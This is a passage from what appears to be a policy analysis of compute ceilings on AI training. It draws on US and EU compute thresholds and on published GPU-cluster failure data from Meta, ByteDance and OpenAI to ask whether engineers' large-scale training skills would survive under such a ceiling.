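| Highest penalty | none in section 4.2 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the Californian law, divides developers by revenue. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each model it releases, with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Every three months they must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

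New York's law is nearly the same as California's after an amendment the governor signed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes one extra step: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the developer only has to list its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the programme's costs.

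Legislators in New York did consider a ban, though on releasing models rather than training them. Their original bill would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed this provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Federal policy has since moved further from bans. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages companies to give the government 30 days' access before releasing a model but forbids federal agencies to require licences or advance clearance, Defense One (2026) reported.

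### What would count under a ceiling

The state laws count all the compute a developer puts into a model, including pretraining and any later material changes. An update that crosses the line means more paperwork if the line is a trigger, but would be illegal if it were a ceiling. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 5 × 10^24 on each round of reinforcement learning. It could carry out four rounds before it had to start a new model. Companies would probably save some of the allowance for later updates, which would make the largest pretraining runs a little smaller than the ceiling allows.

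The definition is much narrower than Aguirre's because it omits the compute used for a "teacher" model. A company could train a teacher and a student with almost 10^26 FLOP each, so engineers would keep a lot of large-scale work that his counting rule would prohibit at the same ceiling.

California's Department of Technology must also review the state's definition every year, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both questions would matter more for a ceiling, because a developer who guessed wrong could lose a whole training run. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed.

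### Runs above the line

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP leaves a gap of only 0.7 to 1.0 factors of ten, and few known models are above the line. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. In a table from about the middle of that year, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and estimated that only two were above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. Grok 4, which came later, is the third known model above the line.

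GPT-4.5 may be a fourth model above the line. The table puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on its benchmark scores, but Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and days used to train it imply at least 1.2 × 10^26. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the line, so an inspector could not enforce this ceiling from public information.

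Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) centrally projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave about 10 and its fast scenario about 80. There seems to be no newer public count. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the central figure may be too high, at least if other companies are similar.

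The history of Grok-3 also bears on how hard the gap is to cross. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-2 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it rates its estimates for both models as high-precision. So in a single model generation, xAI moved from a run well below the line to one about 15 times larger and well above it. That is a bigger step than engineers would face if a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP ended and they returned to runs of 5 × 10^26. The comparison is imperfect because xAI could hire people from other companies that were also expanding, and its engineers had not spent years under a ceiling. Outsiders also don't know how many attempts failed.

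### What goes wrong on 32,000 GPUs

The best public evidence on very large clusters comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026) describes the company's experience with clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips such as the H100. It draws on detailed records from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, and on a short test with 98,000.

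The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, the cluster has about 4,000 servers and the job stops about nine times a day, or once every two and a half hours. At that rate, the 678 interruptions Meta classified would represent about 74 days of training.

| Cause of interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
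| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
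| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and Meta's software dealt with most of them without much human help by finding the faulty server, removing it and restarting the job. The common causes also change as engineers fix things. GPU computation errors were the top cause until Meta tackled specific faults and began isolating faulty GPUs aggressively. Problems with PCIe devices were negligible in the previous version of the system and then became the second most common cause. Engineers who stopped running large clusters for five years would return to different hardware with different faults, so part of what they had forgotten would be out of date anyway.

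Silent data corruption is much harder to handle. A chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, and the job carries on with bad numbers. Meta traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to find the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

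Meta's engineers then built a test for such servers. They run the same short piece of training several times on one server, with the same data and all randomness switched off. A healthy server produces exactly the same model each time, so any difference indicates a fault. Because this test needs no large training run, engineers could keep using and improving it under almost any ceiling, though they would have fewer chances to see how corruption first shows up in a very large model.

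Engineers also practised finding faults on smaller jobs. When one GPU stops responding, thousands of others wait for it, and Meta has a program that traces the delay back to its source. To test the program, the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs that each ran on a few hundred GPUs. The program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

### Why restarting everything fails at 100,000 GPUs

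Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every GPU works on its share of the data, then the GPUs combine their results and update the model together. A normal step in Meta's system takes about 20 seconds. If one GPU fails, the others cannot finish the step, so the job stops and resumes from the last saved copy of the model.

The cost of this method depends on two numbers:

share of time lost = time to restart ÷ time between failures

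On 32,000 GPUs, Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its training time. A failure occurred every two and a half hours, so Meta lost roughly five to eight minutes to each one. Engineers can tolerate this loss, and ByteDance uses the same basic design.

Failures are more frequent on larger clusters, and Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting also takes longer, because the GPUs must set up their connections with each other before training can resume. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the set-up time rose about twelvefold for about a sixfold increase in GPUs.

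Finding replacement servers can take another five minutes, although Meta cut this by keeping spare ones ready. The first step after a restart takes several minutes instead of 20 seconds, partly because the system must prepare data and compile code. Loading the saved model and checking the machines also take time, but this time grows little with cluster size. In total, a restart on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes.

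The job therefore trains for eight minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time. The real share would be lower, because this calculation leaves out any training done since the last saved copy, which the GPUs have to repeat. To lose only 4% of the time, as on the smaller cluster, Meta would have to restart 100,000 GPUs in about 43 seconds, roughly the length of two normal training steps.

If the failure rate per server had stayed the same, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes, but an interval of 18 minutes means 80 failures a day. Larger clusters may break down more often per server, for example because their networks have to connect several buildings, but Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. It matters a lot for their argument because, with 50 minutes between failures, a 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training,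 and restarting everything would be wasteful but workable.

Outside evidence does not settle which figure is right. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. That is closer to 18 minutes than to 50, but it is based on an assumed link lifetime rather than recorded failures.

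### Meta's alternative

Meta's new method divides the cluster into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. The full-scale test used 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, spread over four buildings. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the other 11 keep training while that group restarts with a replacement server.

The model has changed in the returning group's absence, so that group copies the current version from a healthy group while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, the other groups send their proposed changes to the model, and the returning group sends zeros. All 12 groups then apply the same total, so they finish the step with identical models.

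A repair still takes 10 minutes, but Meta calculates that the whole cluster stands still for only three of them. It runs with 11 of its 12 groups for the other seven. Effective training time is therefore:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The improvement from 44% to 80% would let the same cluster finish a run in little more than half the time. But the improvement is partly a projection, and the 80% figure seems to rely on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. When the engineers shut down a group on purpose, the cluster stalled for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds or so when the group came back. This total of nearly five minutes would give about 72%.

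Both problems behind those fixes are examples of scale-dependent engineering. A system that smooths sudden changes in power use reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once, and added 45 seconds to the stall. A bug that made the groups reorganise their connections unnecessarily added another 45 seconds. Meta found both in a single short experiment, so engineers evidently don't always need a long run to learn things on a very large cluster that they missed on smaller ones.

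Meta gets little practice at this size even without a ceiling. Salpekar and colleagues say that regular tests on 100,000 GPUs are impractical, and they were waiting for that many to become available again. Meanwhile, they simulate a large cluster on ordinary processors, skipping the real calculations but keeping the messages and scheduling. The simulation showed that the groups would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut the delay to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same delay on the real cluster. The simulation cannot find faults in code that runs on the GPUs.

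They also had to check that losing groups in the middle of training did not damage the model. They trained models with three billion active parameters on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens each, and found no lasting harm. By the usual rule, each run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of a 10^26 ceiling. The engineers admit that it is questionable whether such results hold at full scale, but say that almost nobody can afford repeated full-scale comparisons and that applying what works in small runs has served them well.

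### The same cluster under lower ceilings

A ceiling on total FLOP shortens practice on a large cluster but does not forbid it. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At one failure every 18 minutes, the engineers would deal with about 2,300 failures in that time. Lowering the ceiling by a factor of ten would cut both figures by the same factor.

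| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s | Failures, one every 18 minutes | Failures, one every 50 minutes | Numerical errors and silent corruption (5.5% of failures at the 18-minute rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 2,300 | 830 | about 126 |
| 10^25 | 2.9 days | 230 | 83 | about 13 |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 23 | 8 | about 1 |

A utilization of 40% is slightly high for a cluster this size. Meta's GPUs ran at about 45% of their peak speed between failures. If they spent 80% of the time training, overall utilization would be 36%, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32 days. If the engineers restarted everything after each failure, utilization would be about 20%, and the run would take 58 days. Engineers on a worse system get more failures to practise on.

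Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a team could train for a month at a time on a cluster as large as the largest used for training today. Even a seven-hour run would show whether the team could start the job, recover from failures and bring repaired groups back. The engineers could also cause extra failures on purpose, as Meta did.

Hardware faults depend on how long the cluster runs, not on which model it is training. If a company did 100 separate runs of 10^24 FLOP one after another, it would use the cluster for the same 29 days and see about the same 2,300 failures as in one run of 10^26. Under a ceiling of 10^24, the state laws' counting rule would allow this as long as each run produced a new model. If the company kept training the same model from a saved copy, the compute would add up and the second run would break the ceiling.

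### Would anyone pay for short runs?

These runs are legal and cost only modestly more than training the same model on a smaller cluster, which weakens the objection that no company would tie up 100,000 GPUs for seven hours to do one. A run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 694,000 GPU-hours, whether the company uses 1,000 GPUs for a month or 100,000 for seven hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1.4 million. The extra cost comes from the larger cluster's lower efficiency. If it trains for 80% of the time and a smaller one for 96%, the company pays about 20% more, or some $280,000.

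The time the company saves by spending that money depends heavily on the ceiling. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on 32,000 GPUs, so moving to 100,000 saves two months, which companies competing to release models first would surely pay for. The saving is six days for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 15 hours for 10^24. The objection is therefore weak for a ceiling of 10^26, but it gets much stronger as the ceiling falls.

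A huge cluster is also inefficient for training smaller models. A model with 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP. If each step used 50 million tokens, 100,000 H100s would finish a step in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 20 seconds in Meta's system. The GPUs would have to combine their results nearly 30 times as often, sometimes between buildings, and would probably spend more of their time waiting. Training an oversized model on less text would avoid this, but the company would get a worse model for its money.

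Meta ran a short test on 98,000 GPUs. At the speed it measured, an hour of testing uses about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so several hours would fit under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. But Meta was preparing for longer training runs on clusters of that size. A company legally barred from such runs would have less reason to rehearse them, unless a government paid for the exercise or the company expected the ceiling to rise.

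A training team might also borrow part of a cluster built for other work, for a few hours or days. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. A team using the whole site at 40% utilization would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. As data centres grow, a fixed ceiling on total FLOP would limit the largest clusters to shorter and shorter runs.

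### What only a long run would teach

Some problems take time to appear, and silent corruption is the clearest example in Meta's data. A seven-hour run on 100,000 GPUs would have about one numerical error or case of silent corruption, and the investigation could last longer than the run. Engineers could still find the bad server afterwards, but they would not have to decide halfway through training a valuable model whether to stop the run, return to a copy from several days earlier, or carry on and hope that the damage was small. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would allow a month-long run in which such decisions could arise, while a ceiling of 10^25 would allow less than three days.

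A team would also be unlikely to see rare faults in a short run. Of the 678 interruptions Meta recorded, two came from cooling and two from ordinary system memory. At those rates, a team would expect about seven of each in 2,300 failures, but would probably see neither in 23. A series of short runs would restore practice with such faults, since the same servers would keep working for weeks.

Slow networks are easier to encounter. Ferrero and colleagues describe "gray failures", in which a part keeps working at reduced speed and delays every GPU without stopping the job. They cite evidence that gray failures caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, so even a seven-hour run leaves time to notice one and work around it. They tested their own remedy with eight GPUs and simulations.

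Other late problems come from the model or the training schedule, and a series of short runs would not reproduce them. Meta requires every group of GPUs to train on each piece of its data exactly once, so a group that keeps failing will fall behind and may still be working when the others have finished. Salpekar and colleagues say this is rarely severe, but the delay has more time to build up in a longer run. Small rounding errors also have more time to build up, and the model reaches some faults in the training data only after several weeks.

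Engineers who wanted a long run under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP could use fewer GPUs, training on 32,000 H100s for three months or on 10,000 for more than nine. They could not keep 100,000 working on one model for the 145 days that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take. That longer run would have about 11,600 failures, though most of those after the first month would presumably be of kinds the team had already seen. There is no public record of which new kinds of failure appear between day 29, when a run of that size would reach the ceiling, and day 145, so it is hard to say how much a team would miss by stopping there.

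## The 10^25 FLOP line in EU law, read as a ceiling

Lowering the ceiling by another factor of ten, to 10^25 FLOP, would make the largest legal training run smaller than the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Engineers could no longer legally train models at a scale that about a dozen developers had reached by mid-2025. The figure comes from the European Union's AI Act, under which exceeding it triggers additional obligations.

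### What Article 51 does

Article 51 of the Act determines which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and take on extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

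A developer whose model is above the 10^25 FLOP line can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. Inspectors could not enforce a ceiling with these exceptions just by counting computation, so a treaty would probably adopt only the number.

Under the Act's preamble, training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. If a treaty copied this rule, a company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training data with another model would have 7 × 10^24 left for the training itself.

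The 10^25 FLOP threshold fits the market of December 2023, when the EU's negotiators settled the text. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was new that month. The threshold covered the strongest models of the day and very little else. It looks like a round number placed just below the frontier, and probably was not calculated from how much compute makes a model dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute as one of the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny, which is a much weaker claim than that every model above a given figure should be illegal.

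The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that does not need a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. He expected tens of models to pass the line in the following months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. There is no sign that the Commission had moved the 10^25 line by early December 2026.

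The latest detailed count of models above the line is still Epoch AI's list of 33 from mid-2025. Epoch AI names another 22 that it thinks are below the line but cannot confidently rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight of the models. The median for the other 25 is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of them would have exceeded a 10^25 ceiling by a fairly small margin. The models of 2026 are probably further above it, but no public list shows how far.

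### The pause button

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the ceiling in one of the plans they compare. That plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), gives 10^25 as an example of the initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but describes it as a trigger for higher scrutiny rather than a limit on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues clearly want a ban on training above some threshold, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so his later reading deserves some weight. Still, 10^25 is better understood as a possible starting value than as a figure they argue for.

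Their "pause button" is a system for temporarily halting large training runs, which the parties might one day restart. Some of its tools would build limits into the chips, such as a FLOP cap or a requirement for a valid licence to operate. Other tools would track chips from the factory to the user, check who buys computing power, or restrict how many chips manufacturers make and export.

The type of limit matters for engineering practice as much as the FLOP threshold does. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider restricting how chips connect and fixing the configuration of clusters, as well as capping total FLOP. If regulators fixed clusters at 1,000 chips, engineers could spend nine months on a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP and never work on a large cluster. Production quotas would take effect more slowly, because companies would keep their existing clusters but build fewer new ones.

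Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the ceiling to come down as algorithms improve. They suggest that experts run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the ceiling when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. They leave open which tests to use, and want a large safety margin until testing improves. Aguirre cites a rate from image recognition, at which the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would drop to 4 × 10^24 after one year and to about 10^24 after two and a half.

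The EU threshold, by contrast, is under pressure to rise. As more models cross it, more companies take on duties that legislators meant for a few, and the simplest remedy is to raise it. A treaty limit that started from the EU figure could therefore soon be much lower than the EU's own threshold.

### The American dispute over 10^25

In late November 2026, David Sacks attacked a 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic had proposed. On 10 June, the company had published a policy framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the framework's duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggested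 reviewing these criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the bill represented its June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, so crossing the compute line would not be enough.

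Sacks responded on X almost at once. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post of 17 October, in which he asks whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier and predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones. Safety advocates also attacked the bill, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. On 20 October Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

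Sacks put the line about 100 times below the frontier, which is roughly right. He is also right that compute alone is now a poor test of a company's size. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which a well-funded startup can afford. But the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework would exempt such a startup. His objection applies to the framework only if the bill drops those tests or if many startups grow large enough to meet them.

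If 10^25 FLOP were a ceiling, the low cost of a training run would help keep engineers in practice, because many companies and most governments could pay for one.

### What the ceiling would forbid

Training GPT-4 took about twice as much compute as this ceiling would permit, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as much. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would also have been illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would have been well within the limit.

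Engineers could still build a 405-billion-parameter model and start training it as Meta did. They would reach the ceiling after 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11), or about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the text Meta used. They would split the model across the same number of chips and face most of the problems that arise in the first weeks. But they would miss the last three quarters of the run, including the final stages in which developers usually adjust the data and the learning rate. To practise a whole run, a team would have to plan a shorter one or choose a smaller model.

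Such a run is now small for the biggest data centres. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month in December 2025. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. At the Atlanta site's speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 15 hours. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut that time to about an hour and a half.

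### Failures at 16,384 and 9,600 GPUs

Engineers would still have to deal with frequent hardware failures in training runs of about this size. Meta pretrained Llama 3's largest model, one such run, on 16,384 H100s. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the length as 54 days and cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, or about 466 failures in total. At 40% utilization the full run would have taken 67 days, so the 54 days may cover only the part for which Meta published records.

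One failure every 2.78 hours on 16,384 GPUs is one per 45,500 GPU-hours. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours on a cluster of any size. If failures are independent, the run should have about 150 of them, and they come closer together on a larger cluster.

| H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time between failures | Failures in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 145 days | 23 hours | about 150 |
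| 9,600 | 30 days | 4.7 hours | about 150 |
| 16,384 | 18 days | 2.8 hours | about 150 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 27 minutes | about 150 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Even so, engineers under this ceiling could practise on a very large cluster or a very long run, but not both at once. An engineer who runs 2,000 GPUs for five months deals with as many failures as one who runs 100,000 for three days, but has almost a day to recover from each.

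ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published more about how its engineers handle failures. Wan and colleagues describe its system for keeping training jobs running, which achieved up to 97% productive time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, so the job lost a little under three days. If those GPUs were about as fast as H100s, the job used roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP and would have reached the ceiling after one month.

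The same system identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. These figures cover ByteDance's whole training platform, which ran 778,135 jobs in that period, rather than the single job on 9,600 GPUs. In an explicit failure, an error message or exit code points to the cause. Detection usually takes about a minute, and finding the faulty machine takes another two to 15 minutes. In an implicit failure, the job hangs, slows down or produces nonsense without a clear signal. One hang took the engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and they needed over eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that were silently miscalculating.

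| What happened on ByteDance's platform | Incidents in three months | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in CUDA, the software layer that runs programs on GPUs | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Engineers stopping a job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Overloaded processors | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Processors running out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Jobs hanging | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Jobs slowing down | 442 | 0.8% |
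| Invalid numbers in the calculation | 148 | 0.3% |

There were only about seven incidents for every 100 jobs, so most jobs must have been short or small. Together they still produced thousands of hangs and errors for engineers to learn from. Almost all of this practice would remain legal under a ceiling of 10^25, which would forbid only the few largest jobs. Practice with invalid numbers may be an exception. Invalid numbers account for 0.3% of ByteDance's incidents. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 5.5% of the interruptions. The two companies classify incidents differently, but the difference is what one would expect if such faults become more common, or harder to ignore, in large jobs.

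Many faults come from people rather than hardware. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents that involved hangs, illegal memory access or invalid numbers in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Engineers' own code caused 47 of them. The frequency of such faults depends on how often a team changes its software, and a team training at 10^25 FLOP would have as much reason to change it as any other. On one ByteDance job with 1,000 GPUs, stops caused by engineers and hardware faults split ten days of training into 28 stretches.

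ByteDance's remedies would also still be worth practising, because a month on 9,600 GPUs would give engineers plenty of chances to use them all. When the system cannot quickly find a faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspects, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle wastes more than removing a few healthy ones by mistake. It keeps tested spare machines ready and can revert to earlier code if a new version seems to be at fault. It also holds minor code updates until the next unavoidable failure, which avoids a separate stop.

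Other lessons require more compute than the ceiling allows. Wan and colleagues say that methods tuned in small tests are often inefficient in large jobs, so engineers keep improving them during the run. They also warn that new code can contain errors that small tests don't reveal. An 18-day run gives a team less time than a three-month one to find such errors, fix them and check the fixes. And when a job uses nearly all of a company's machines, there are too few spares to replace every suspect one, so engineers urgently need to find the exact fault. A company that trained on 9,600 of its 100,000 GPUs would always have enough spares.

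### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as GPT-4, which was already just above the 10^25 line. This move is the closest publicly documented example of what engineers would face if such a ceiling ended. In April 2025 the company published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on algorithms and data efficiency. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, quotes many of their remarks.

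Under OpenAI's convention, each whole version number represents a hundredfold increase in training compute and each half number a tenfold increase. This implies that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. That total is within the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and training days, and is further evidence that the model was above the American 10^26 line.

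The project began about two years before the model's release, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The engineers spent roughly the first year preparing. They started from a configuration they trusted, close to GPT-4's, and added new features one at a time in large trial runs, checking that each gain persisted as the runs grew. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an account based on the recording, explains that gains in small experiments often vanish or reverse at a larger size. Six to nine months before the launch, the engineers ran an especially large trial to test whether the model's design and the computer system worked well together.

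Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the system it used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to spread the run over several. They also had to change how the system tracked the model's state. They started the run with many problems unsolved, because solving them all first would have delayed it too long.

The early weeks went badly. A new generation of hardware fails often at first, and engineers need time to learn which faults are typical and remove their causes. At one point, the company's status tracker showed a forecast of two years for the run. The forecast fell to an acceptable length as the team fixed problems during training. Some of these changes helped more than the team had expected.

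One bug took much longer to find than the rest. The run crashed occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, and the team was also chasing several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the actual one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in torch.sum, a basic function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the public software library that most AI developers use. OpenAI mostly ran its own code for heavy calculations and used PyTorch's for minor cases, so people suspected their own code first. The fault occurred only with certain patterns of data, which triggered a rarely used part of the function that read the wrong part of memory. An engineer corrected one line, and all the symptoms disappeared.

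This bug might have appeared without a frontier run. If each GPU had the same small chance of triggering it, a job on a hundredth as many GPUs would have crashed once in 10,000 to 100,000 steps. That is often enough to happen in a long run, but engineers could easily blame faulty hardware, restart the job and forget about it. In the recording, Tootoonchian said more generally that a keen observer could see many of these problems in smaller runs, but that events that are rare there become catastrophic in large ones. On this view, a large run mainly forces people to pay attention to problems they could often have found in smaller ones.

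But no team would need to use several clusters at once for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Tootoonchian also said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could keep running, and that the next tenfold step would need a new approach to surviving faults. OpenAI has since built part of such an approach. In StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), the transcript of a May interview, OpenAI's Greg Steinbrecher and Mark Handley describe a new network protocol that spreads each message over many paths, so that a broken link no longer crashes the job. Engineers had wanted it because they kept getting up at night to repair large runs. People who had trained only at 10^25 FLOP might have taken much longer to see the need for it.

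### Five to ten people

Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, and Paino answered that five to ten people could probably do it. Altman had just recalled an effort that took hundreds of people and almost everyone at OpenAI. According to Deciphr AI's notes, he was talking about GPT-4.5, though some press reports took him to mean GPT-4. Paino based his estimate on GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's level, which OpenAI had trained using much of what it learned while preparing GPT-4.5. He said that run had needed far fewer people.

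A pessimist about skill retention could take this as a warning that engineers would lose skills under a fixed ceiling. Runs of a familiar size become routine, and a few people with good tools can finish them without learning much. The hard parts of GPT-4.5 came from going beyond what the team had done before, which nobody would do again under a fixed ceiling. Most of the several hundred people who now work on the largest runs would have to change jobs. Those who stayed would repeat runs that a modern data centre completes in less than a day.

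The same estimate can support the opposite conclusion, because keeping ten people in practice is cheap. Suppose each person costs $1 million a year and the team does a run of 10^25 FLOP every three months, at $14 million per run. The total is $66 million a year, or 1.3% of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A government could afford several such teams. The work also wouldn't become pure repetition, because each new generation of chips would bring its own early failures, as GPT-4.5's did, even if the permitted FLOP total never changed.

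Neither conclusion can rest on the estimate alone, because the people who made it had just finished a run about ten times larger than GPT-4's, and the smaller job looked easy by comparison. Their proposed team would also have inherited the software, diagnostic tools and list of solved problems from GPT-4.5, and would have had colleagues to look after the cluster. In the first years of a ceiling, a company could pick its ten people from engineers like these. Ten years later, many of them would have retired or changed fields, and their successors would have worked only at 10^25 FLOP and below. We can't infer from Paino's answer how many of those successors it would take to retrain GPT-4, let alone to go further.

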